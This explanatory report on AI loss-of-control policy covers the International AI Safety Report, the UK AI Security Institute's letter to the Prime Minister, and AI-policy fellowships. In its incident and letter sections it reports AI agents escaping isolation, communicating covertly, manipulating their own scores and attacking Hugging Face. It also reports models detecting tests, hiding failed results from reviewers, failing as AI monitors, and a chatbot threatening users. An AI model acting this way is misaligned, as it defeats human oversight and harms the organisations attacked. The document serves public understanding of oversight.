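The edition covers evidence published before December 2025 and was soon out of date. The International AI Safety Report judged that AI could not yet work alone for the long periods that loss of control would probably require. Since then, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR's newer measurements showed AI handling much longer tasks.

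Bengio also co-chairs the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. In September 2026, the panel announced its findings on the Hugging Face incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It concluded that the agents had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, which are close to the three conditions in the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The panel thought basic security failures were the obvious explanation, but was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

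The panel defines loss of control more broadly than the report does, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. People stopped the agents in July, so they never lost control by the report's definition, but they did by the panel's if they could not count on stopping such agents again.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review published in October 2026, is more cautious about the evidence and finds only "weak plausibility" for loss of control. According to the review, the evidence that models understand their own situation is highly contested, whereas Bengio and colleagues thought that leading models were starting to show this understanding reliably. But the review attributes its low rating to immature testing methods and warns against taking the rating as a sign of low risk.

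### The evidence dilemma

Bengio calls the choice this leaves policymakers the evidence dilemma. If they act early, their rules may be unnecessary or ineffective, and may be hard to remove. If they wait for clear evidence, people may be harmed in the meantime, or it may be too late to prevent the harm. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that the UN panel made the same point in July 2026.

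One partial answer is a conditional commitment: a developer agrees in advance to add safeguards if tests reveal a specified dangerous ability. Nobody has to pay for the safeguards until there is a reason for them. But this relies on the tests, and a model that recognises a test may not show what it can do. Another answer is to require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, so that a lack of evidence delays the release rather than the precautions.

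### Can a demand for evidence cause delay?

The dilemma is worse if governments wait for evidence that never arrives. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this will often happen, because companies control much of the evidence. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Both editions of the International AI Safety Report give a chatbot's threats, apparently Bing Chat's, as an example of misalignment, and both have to rely on what a user reported.

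Companies also have a legal reason not to record dangers. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning American businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help their opponents in a lawsuit. Unless the law requires documentation, a company may find it safest to write nothing down. A long run without accidents is also weak evidence of safety, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986.

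Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison is only partly fair. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, so the industry was disputing existing evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

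Casper and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence.

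They list 15 goals of this kind, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, records of computing use, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had at least partly met 14 of them. Britain had met only one, by creating its AI Security Institute.

Suppose strict containment rules would cost developers £100 million a year, and scientists would need three years to find out whether the danger was real. Acting now could waste £300 million, while waiting would leave people unprotected for three years. If a reporting rule that cost £5 million a year produced the answer after one year, the government would risk only £5 million and one year without protection. To get that answer, the regulator would also need staff who could interpret the reports.

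### The case for waiting

Casper and colleagues quote several people who want firmer evidence first. Bommasani and 16 co-authors, in an article on science- and evidence-based AI policy, think that "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan argue that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence mean little, because there are no past cases to check them against. The investor Martin Casado first wants to know what AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues object that the Bommasani article did not disclose the business ties of five of its 17 authors. This objection is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it does not answer the article's argument.

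Waiting makes most sense when a bad rule would be harder to undo than the harm it was meant to prevent. Europe's computing threshold is a useful example, since a study for the Commission recommended changing it just two years later. Rules based on a mistaken idea of the danger can also use up political support that a better rule would need. A government that waits a year can still legislate, with better information.

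This reasoning fails if the first disaster is irreversible, and experts disagree about how likely that is. It is also a weaker argument against process rules, which are usually cheaper and easier to change. Both sides can cite the July incident. It supplied evidence about uncontrolled agents without a catastrophe, as people who favour waiting would have hoped, but much of that evidence depended on OpenAI's consent.

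In practice, the two sides are fairly close. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper both helped write the International AI Safety Report. Bommasani also worked on the report by California's expert group, which recommended disclosure and incident reporting.

### What scientists can agree on

People who disagree about the danger can still agree on what to study. Experts who think loss of control is implausible and experts who think it is likely would both learn something from a test that a model could not recognise as a test. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes the first edition's sentence about the three expert views and treats the disagreement as a reason to develop better methods of assessing risk.

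Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the consensus after a meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. People from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, as did people from Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance. Rivals can cooperate on much of this research because sharing the results puts them at little disadvantage.

On loss of control, the contributors want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and clear red lines for dangerous abilities. They also want ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI. They made society's ability to withstand accidents and misuse a separate area of research because prevention has often failed. The priorities range from child safety to biological weapons, so a government with a limited research budget would still have to choose among them.

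The contributors say more directly than the report's writers what they need from policymakers. They hope to influence research funding, and they want secure access for independent testers and more transparency, reporting and accountability from developers. Several of these requests resemble the goals in the "Pitfalls" paper, which is not surprising, since Casper was a lead writer of both.

### What governments have done with the report

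Governments have circulated the report. *First key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces the October update and names Liming Zhu as the country's representative on the panel. This shows that officials thought the update worth reading, but not that it influenced a decision.

Loss of control has also entered regulation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which treats loss of control as a systemic risk. It does not credit the International AI Safety Report with either. Shared contributors are a clearer connection. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the European code, and Bommasani worked on the report that preceded SB 53. They may have drawn on the international report, but they already knew the underlying research and might have given the same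 advice anyway.

Britain has a mixed record of taking up the report's findings, although its own institute helps run the secretariat. The first edition had a full section on loss of control, but the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the government published later that year, left the subject out. Kanishka Narayan, who wrote a foreword to the second edition, acknowledged the risk in a written answer to Parliament, but he could have learned about it from his own officials rather than from the report.

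Bengio does give advice when he speaks for himself. At the launch of the second edition, he told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he called for immediate action and accused AI companies of admitting to catastrophic risks while offering no convincing solutions. Governments get a clear message from the person who knows the report best, but those that dislike the message may find it easier to dismiss the report as a campaigner's work. If governments do act, it will be hard to tell whether the report, the speech or the July incident persuaded them.

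## The UK AI Security Institute and its letter to the Prime Minister

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read to a committee of MPs from a letter he had received the day before from Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the government's AI Security Institute. They told him that AI might improve faster than people's ability to control it. The institute's staff can examine some models before release and report their findings directly to ministers, whereas Bengio's experts mostly review other people's evidence.

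### From taskforce to security institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, with £100 million to spend. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just written in the *Financial Times* that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers argued that some tests require such sensitive knowledge that only governments can run them. For example, someone checking whether a model could help build a biological weapon needs to know which steps attackers find hard. Ministers also thought they could not write effective rules for AI until they understood it better.

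The AI Security Institute soon had more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, although it paid less than the companies did. Jade Leung, who had worked in the Oxford programme that became GovAI and later led a governance team at OpenAI, was for a time both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. An idea from that programme could now reach Downing Street without passing through a think tank. The institute has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which gets about $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

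In February 2025, the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced closer work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. AI Now, an American research institute critical of AI companies, saw this as a move towards using frontier AI in defence, where the technology's vulnerability to cyberattack could threaten national security.

Loss of control stayed on the agenda. Kyle told Parliament that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and he cited Bengio's 2025 report. This is clearer evidence than most that the report reached British policy. But the AI Security Institute lists cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse first among its priority risks. These risks come from people, and the Home Office and the defence ministry already had reasons to care about them. The new name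 probably made the institute easier to defend inside government but drew attention away from the part of its work closest to existential risk.

### Testing by permission

The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute relies on companies' goodwill, and that this worked well for most of three years. Its pre-release tests found dozens of vulnerabilities. Ten other countries set up similar bodies, often with British help, and several national institutes now use Inspect, the UK institute's free software for running tests.

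In September 2026 it became obvious that, under this arrangement, the institute could lose its main source of evidence because a foreign government objected. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes how the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham about it in the Commons. Politico then reported that the White House had asked the leading companies to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

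A British law would only partly solve this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company under orders from Washington might choose not to sell there.

Even full access before release can come too late. As ai-monitor emphasises in *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of the letter, companies may use their best models internally for months before anyone outside sees them. The fictional company in *AI 2027* escapes British scrutiny this way.

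### From the July incident to the letter

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation began communicating through an unauthorised message board. Over five days they coordinated to manipulate their own scores, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to ai-monitor. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments.

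Burnham became prime minister the same month. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, by then minister for AI. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asks what companies must report after such an incident, whether those requirements are adequate and whether voluntary commitments are still enough. It also asks about an adviser's new job at Anthropic. Bowerman's group had once struggled to think of policies that a committee could discuss, but a committee chair was now asking the government about rules for companies.

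Five days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention surged, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Later that month, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" and would use its G20 presidency to seek global standards for frontier AI (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

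His AI minister was more guarded. Narayan (2026) told another committee chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to any of them. A few days later, he told *Fortune* that testing was "good but clearly insufficient". He was worried about models that go beyond their instructions, but said it takes some severe leaps of logic to turn this into an existential question (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*).

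In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a committee also complained that it had waited almost two months for the institute to answer its request for a meeting, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs were away. The institute did appear on 13 October, when Byrne's committee opened an inquiry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes three panels that day. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained why they had left, representatives of four AI companies responded, and the institute's staff gave evidence alongside senior officials.

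Ten days later, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose, and described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew. On 18 November, Byrne's committee published its findings. In the last week of the month, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. Burnham later said the attackers had used AI tools.

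He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday 28 November. The letter is dated the next day, and he read from it on the Monday.

### What the directors told Burnham

De Zoete and Burnikell's four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) connects two trends. Companies are giving more of the work of building AI to AI systems, and people are finding it harder to check what those systems do. If both continue, AI systems would pass more of their own design on to the next generation while human supervision weakened.

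The table lists the main figures reported by ai-monitor, by Faisal (2026) in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, and by Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

| Claim | Evidence | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
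| AI does more of the research | An OpenAI researcher directs almost six working days of agent work each day, up from half a day at the start of the year | OpenAI |
| This speeds up progress | Models are improving about twice as fast as before | METR, using companies' internal data |
| Dangerous abilities are growing faster | The length of cyber task that AI can do alone was doubling every eight months, and by February in under five | The institute |
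| Models notice tests | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, suspected a test in 85% of runs | The institute |
| AI is an unreliable supervisor | Astra missed 19% of known violations in another model's records, and 51% when it could also read that model's reasoning | The institute |

The first three rows depend on data from companies, which could exaggerate how much AI does in order to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation. The institute adds more in the last three rows, because few outsiders could have run these tests. The change in doubling time from eight months to five means that tasks become about 5.3 times longer in a year, rather than 2.8 times.

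The supervision result matters because companies already depend on AI to monitor AI. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor, and an automated system flagged about 100,000 records of their work. People read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Astra did much worse as a supervisor when it could read the other model's reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning included plausible excuses.

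The 85% figure is harder to interpret. In 200 runs, it would leave only 30 in which Astra behaved as if nobody was checking. But its significance also depends on how often Astra suspects a test when an ordinary customer is using it. If that rate is also 85%, Astra's suspicions don't help it to behave well only during tests.

Faisal quotes de Zoete and Burnikell as writing that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The techniques may still work, but nobody can yet show that they will, and a company that keeps building is taking the risk that they fail on everyone's behalf.

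### How the warning changed as it travelled

In the central sentence, as Burnham read it, the directors believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could outpace people's ability to supervise and control it if development continues "on the current course". They give no date or probability. The phrase "on the current course" leaves open the possibility that a government could change the outcome. In the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, staff added that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

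Putting the doubt in the middle of the sentence was good drafting, because nobody can quote the whole sentence without it. Burnham read it in full, and news agencies repeated it. The rest of the message lost more of its caution. De Zoete and Burnikell had called it highly uncertain whether AI could build better AI without any human involvement, but Burnham told the MPs that this prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that these were his own words. Within a few hours, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), had attributed them to the institute.

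Burnham may well have read the evidence correctly, given how fast the companies' figures had changed. But if progress slows, critics could blame the institute for a claim it did not make.

The letter also leaves out some of what existential-risk researchers worry about. The passages Burnham read refer to "potentially significant consequences for harm", and he spoke of a dangerous tipping point, not of extinction. This made the warning easier for a government to adopt, especially one whose AI minister had doubted the existential case two months earlier. But the researchers' argument for strong precautions depends on the possibility that society could not recover from the harm, and a recoverable harm may justify only modest precautions.

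### Four principles and a plan for the G20

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles, which Burnham calls guardrails. He wants G20 countries to accept them in a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

The passages Burnham read to MPs describe a danger but do not propose a law, so the principles must have come partly from elsewhere. Burnham credited the institute and his conversations with AI companies and other leaders. Byrne thought the principles echoed his committee's report. Burnham's G20 plan was about two months older than the letter. De Zoete and Burnikell gave him new reasons for it and a good occasion to announce it.

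| Principle | What a rule would still have to settle |
|---|---|
| Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Which tests a developer must pass, and who can order it to stop |
| Transparency: developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Which incidents count, the deadline, who receives the report, and whether internal models are covered |
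| Independent verification: outside experts can check how developers manage risks | Who qualifies, what they may see, and what happens if a company refuses |
| AI for good: the public benefits, and bad actors cannot get dangerous tools | Who counts as a bad actor, and whether developers may release such models for anyone to download |

The first principle is the hardest to turn into a rule. If no known method makes a model consistently do what its developers intend, a law requiring this would either ban frontier models or be impossible to enforce. A duty to show that staff can detect a failure and shut the system down within a set time would be more practical, because an inspector could test it.

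Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already gone into more detail in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in British law and policy. They include the lack of statutory powers to examine models, controls on internal use and training, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop, and protection for whistleblowers. Burnham's principles touch on several of these gaps. His announcement asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, but it did not include a bill requiring them to accept that help.

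The government's cybersecurity bill would require essential services, data centres and some IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As No 10 describes it, the duty falls mainly on the organisations under attack. In a case like the July incident, the victim would have to report the attack, but the developer whose agents did the damage might not. It is also unclear who would receive a developer's report, since the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single British body coordinates the regulation of AI.

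Burnham has promised that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Standards could supply many of the missing definitions, such as what counts as a serious incident. But G20 agreements are not legally binding and need the consent of every member, including China. President Trump has rejected international guardrails, and the White House has reportedly urged G20 members to take a "hands off" approach.

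The timetable is also slow compared with the pace of AI progress. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can handle keeps doubling every five months, it will grow more than fivefold in the year before the summit. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long. Britain could pass its own reporting law sooner, which would give it a working example to show the other members.

### Why the Prime Minister listened

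The institute's measurements gave the letter much of its authority, but they cannot fully explain Downing Street's announcement. Nine months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had also reported that models regularly recognise tests, and that report prompted no comparable announcement. Access to the prime minister was not new either, since Leung already had it when she worked for both the institute and the previous prime minister.

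Incidents and public concern had changed more. The July break-out, Coxon's resignation and the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions all happened within about four months, and Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had risen in importance since he took office. He made his G20 commitment after the first two events and before the letter, so those events probably did more than the letter to get his attention. The companies helped as well. Burnham told MPs that people in the industry were worried and had said intervention was needed, which makes it harder for opponents to dismiss the danger as something outsiders imagined.

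Yet none of this would necessarily have led Burnham to talk about recursive self-improvement. A prime minister would normally respond to a cyberattack on the benefits department by announcing better cyber defences, and Burnham did that too. The warning about AI building AI came from the institute, whose staff had access to the companies' figures and could explain them in four pages. In Kingdon's terms, the incidents opened the policy window and the institute had something ready. It could do so because Sunak had set it up three years earlier, when few voters were asking for it, and Burnham gave him credit for that.

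The letter's publication also depended on Burnham. The institute is part of the government, and advice to ministers normally stays private. A prime minister who disliked the warning could have withheld it, and the public might not have learned of it for 20 years.

### Can testers who need permission also press for regulation?

An institute that relies on companies for access has a reason to avoid annoying them. If it recommended strict rules, they could share fewer models or share them later, which would weaken its evidence. The institute might also soften its findings without anyone asking it to. On this view, the arrangement suits the companies, because government testing makes them look responsible while leaving them free to ignore the results.

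Defenders of voluntary access can cite the letter as evidence that the institute is not timid. It names OpenAI's newest model and describes its failures, including hiding failed results from reviewers, and it uses the companies' own figures to argue that their safety methods may not keep up. Voluntary access also began within months in 2023, whereas a law would have taken years and might have led companies to hand over only what it required.

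The letter is good evidence that dependence has not silenced the institute, but it does not show what staff might have written if their access had been guaranteed. Some evidence is also still unavailable. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham did not promise to make companies disclose such material.

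Parliament could separate testing AI models from regulating the companies that make them. Britain's air accident investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence, while a different body makes the safety rules. The institute could get a legal right to examine models, while a regulator set the duties and fines. Companies would then have less reason to treat the institute's testers as opponents, and less opportunity to shut them out if they did. This would deal with the committee's complaint about access without making scientists responsible for enforcement.

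Cavanaugh and Camilleri would instead make the institute less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing firms grow, establish Inspect as the industry's standard software, and offer official certificates to firms that meet its requirements. They also suggest more research on verification and on ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Both kinds of research would still be useful if Washington cut off access again, and countries would need verification for any international agreement they did not want to take on trust. But private firms also need permission to test a frontier model, so certificates alone would not give them access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recognise that the wider mandate would compete for the same small group of technical staff.

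In December, the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* widened the discussion from the AI Security Institute to the readiness of Burnham's whole government. Departments will need to be ready whatever the G20 decides, because any British reporting rule would require a team to read the reports and someone with the authority to act on them.

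## Fellowships that place AI specialists in government

The British government pays the specialists at its AI Security Institute. In Washington, a senator or federal agency can often get an AI specialist for a year or two at no cost, because a non-profit pays the salary. Much of the money for these posts has come from a foundation that also funds research on existential risk. A fellow can answer the office's questions, but may already have firm views about which questions matter.

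### How a Horizon fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022. He had been recruiting for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and kept meeting people who understood the technology but had never worked in policy. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that they were risky to hire and that few programmes trained them.

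Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces the call for the 2027 fellowships. Applicants answer written questions, interview, provide references, and do a short paid work test. They need to know a technology well but don't need policy experience. From January to March, those selected train part-time and online, learning how the federal government works and how to write a memo. In April and May they approach offices that interest them, with introductions from Horizon, and most get more than one offer. They start work in the summer, usually for one year, which they may be able to extend to two. Junior fellows get six months and can go only to think tanks.

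Horizon pays fellows a base salary of $130,000 ($78,000 for junior fellows and at least $190,000 for a new senior grade), plus $20,000 for benefits and professional development. The host office directs all of a fellow's work, which is not always about existential risk. Early fellows studied technology infrastructure in Africa, biotechnology research in Russia and how to audit AI tools for fairness. But fellows choose which offices to approach, so one who cares about catastrophic risk can apply to a committee that is writing a bill about it.

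According to a job advertisement from early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and had 35 more in its 2026 group, the largest so far. Outside-funded fellows are not unusual in Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon among many programmes, including others for geologists, health specialists and veterans.

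### GovAI's training programmes

GovAI, whose researchers proposed computing thresholds, mainly trains people to do research. Its fellows spend three months in London or Washington on a supervised project of their choice. In GovAI's annual report, its director counts 74 full-time fellows in 2025, but another page lists 81. GovAI received 18,000 applications that year, nearly double the number in 2024. Alumni have gone on to the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

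| | Horizon | GovAI |
|---|---|---|
| What fellows do | Work in a government office or think tank for up to two years | Research a topic for three months |
| Who sets the work | The host office | The fellow, with a supervisor |
| Latest numbers | 35 in the 2026 group | 74 in 2025 |
| What happens afterwards | Over 90% move to full-time jobs in policy or government | About 60% have a longer-term job in AI governance a year later |

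GovAI also hosts researchers for a year and lends some of them to governments. In 2025, people from GovAI worked at Britain's science department and at the OECD. GovAI also planned an autumn 2026 course for congressional and executive branch staff, who already have the jobs that fellows hope to get.

The figures in the last row come from the programmes themselves and measure different things. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 30 of the 130 technologists the programme had placed in Congress, about 23%, became full-time congressional staff. Horizon's much higher figure of 90% includes jobs at think tanks.

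### Questions that no paper foresaw

Suppose a Senate committee is about to vote on a bill requiring AI developers to report dangerous incidents. An hour before the vote, a member proposes exempting anything that happens "during testing". The exemption sounds reasonable, since few people want to punish a company for testing thoroughly. An aide who covers AI along with railways and broadband has no paper on the amendment to consult because it is so new.

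A specialist would remember that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had escaped the limits of a test, so the exemption might cover the best-known AI incident so far. She could suggest exempting only events that stay inside the test environment, a one-sentence change that leaves the rest of the bill alone. This skill is part of what Dafoe meant when he argued that most of the value of research lies outside the written answer.

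Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that, as of October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting such a person directly for his own staff. He said that in other offices AI is "one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle".

An office without expertise cannot easily check a specialist's advice. If the specialist in the example had called the exemption harmless, the senator would probably have believed her.

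### What Politico reported

In October 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for *Fortune*. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

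Politico found fellows working on AI or a closely related issue for each of the three senators Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on to help him write AI legislation. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers. Politico also found fellows in the defence, state and homeland security departments and on two committees that deal with AI.

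Politico also argued that the fellows belonged to an influence network pushing Washington towards long-term risks. Critics feared that this would distract Congress from rules to restrain technology companies now. The fellows' influence is harder to establish than who paid them. Lazzaro's summary doesn't mention any clause that a fellow added or removed, and two of Schumer's three senators were Republicans, so the fellows were not all helping one party. The sums were also modest compared with industry lobbying. At the pay planned for 2027, 35 ordinary fellows would cost about $5.3 million a year, while five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

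Zwetsloot replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the programme independently of Open Philanthropy from the start. He said Horizon takes no positions on policy and refuses money from donors who want a particular policy outcome. He added that people who have worked at AI companies are sometimes those companies' harshest critics. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon also says it does not screen applicants for ideology.

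These are good answers to the charge that a donor tells fellows what to say, but they don't address who applies. If people who already worry about catastrophic risk are the most likely to want a year in Washington working on AI, the donor can get sympathetic fellows without anyone instructing them or screening applications.

In December 2023 Politico reported on RAND's role in President Biden's executive order on AI. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, described Politico's findings in a hostile letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND staff had reportedly given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which required developers to report on their largest models. Cruz added that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress that September. A RAND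 spokesperson said that RAND had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

RAND may therefore have helped bring the computing threshold from research into the order, although Cruz does not say in his letter who suggested the figure. He also noted that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk, and that Matheny sat on Horizon's board. The money probably had less to do with the drafting than the total suggests, because Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates a gift of $10.5 million, apparently part of that total, to October 2023, the month Biden signed the order.

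The grants did not determine RAND's conclusions either. In a catastrophic-risk assessment published a year later, other RAND researchers found the evidence on AI inadequate, a conclusion that a donor worried about AI is unlikely to have wanted.

### The money and the politics since then

In July 2024, Cruz asked four agencies for details of staff brought in to carry out Biden's order under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow people from universities and non-profits. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* (2024) points out that agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office. This makes the assignments hard for outsiders to count. FedScoop reported that Cruz asked the Justice Department that November whether GovAI, as a British organisation, should have registered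 as a foreign agent.

Politico's sources complained that talk of distant dangers would spare the companies from regulation, while Cruz complained that it would produce too much regulation and protect the largest companies from competitors. Either could be right, but the same fellows could hardly have had both effects at once.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) added the case of Ben Buchanan. Matheny, who had founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money, brought in Buchanan from CSET while working in the White House in 2021. Buchanan then helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later supported those limits.

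The details are more favorable to Buchanan than the headline. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Anthropic's letter of support came in 2025, more than two years after the first controls. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Open Philanthropy had funded the think tank where he became known as an expert, and no rule about government salaries would cover that funding.

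Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. That same year, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million grant to RAND in May 2025, partly for a programme that trains people in technology policy.

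Horizon now has more funders. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million, or 39%. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors who do not have to be named in the filings.

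The programmes have continued despite the criticism, and the Trump administration's need for specialists has created opportunities for more of them. In summer 2026 Horizon launched a second scheme to move experienced people into executive branch offices as quickly as possible. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes the scheme as a response to an urgent shortage of staff who understand AI security.

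### Whose values come with the experts?

The complaint about donors would matter less if experts on existential risk supplied only facts. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that these experts also supply contestable values. Both worked in the field, Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at Cambridge's existential-risk centre.

"Democratising Risk" calls the field's founding outlook the techno-utopian approach. It combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest possible sum of wellbeing, and strong longtermism, which gives the far future priority in some of our most important choices. The definition of existential risk depends on this outlook. If an existential catastrophe is any permanent loss of humanity's potential, the term covers both extinction in a nuclear war and a billion years of fair and sustainable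 life without major new technology, which most people would not consider the same kind of disaster.

Few people seem to hold these views. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp admit that an unpopular view can still be correct, but they argue that nobody should stake everyone's future on one contested view. They want researchers to separate the study of extinction from theories about what makes the future valuable, and to let a wider public judge the resulting policies.

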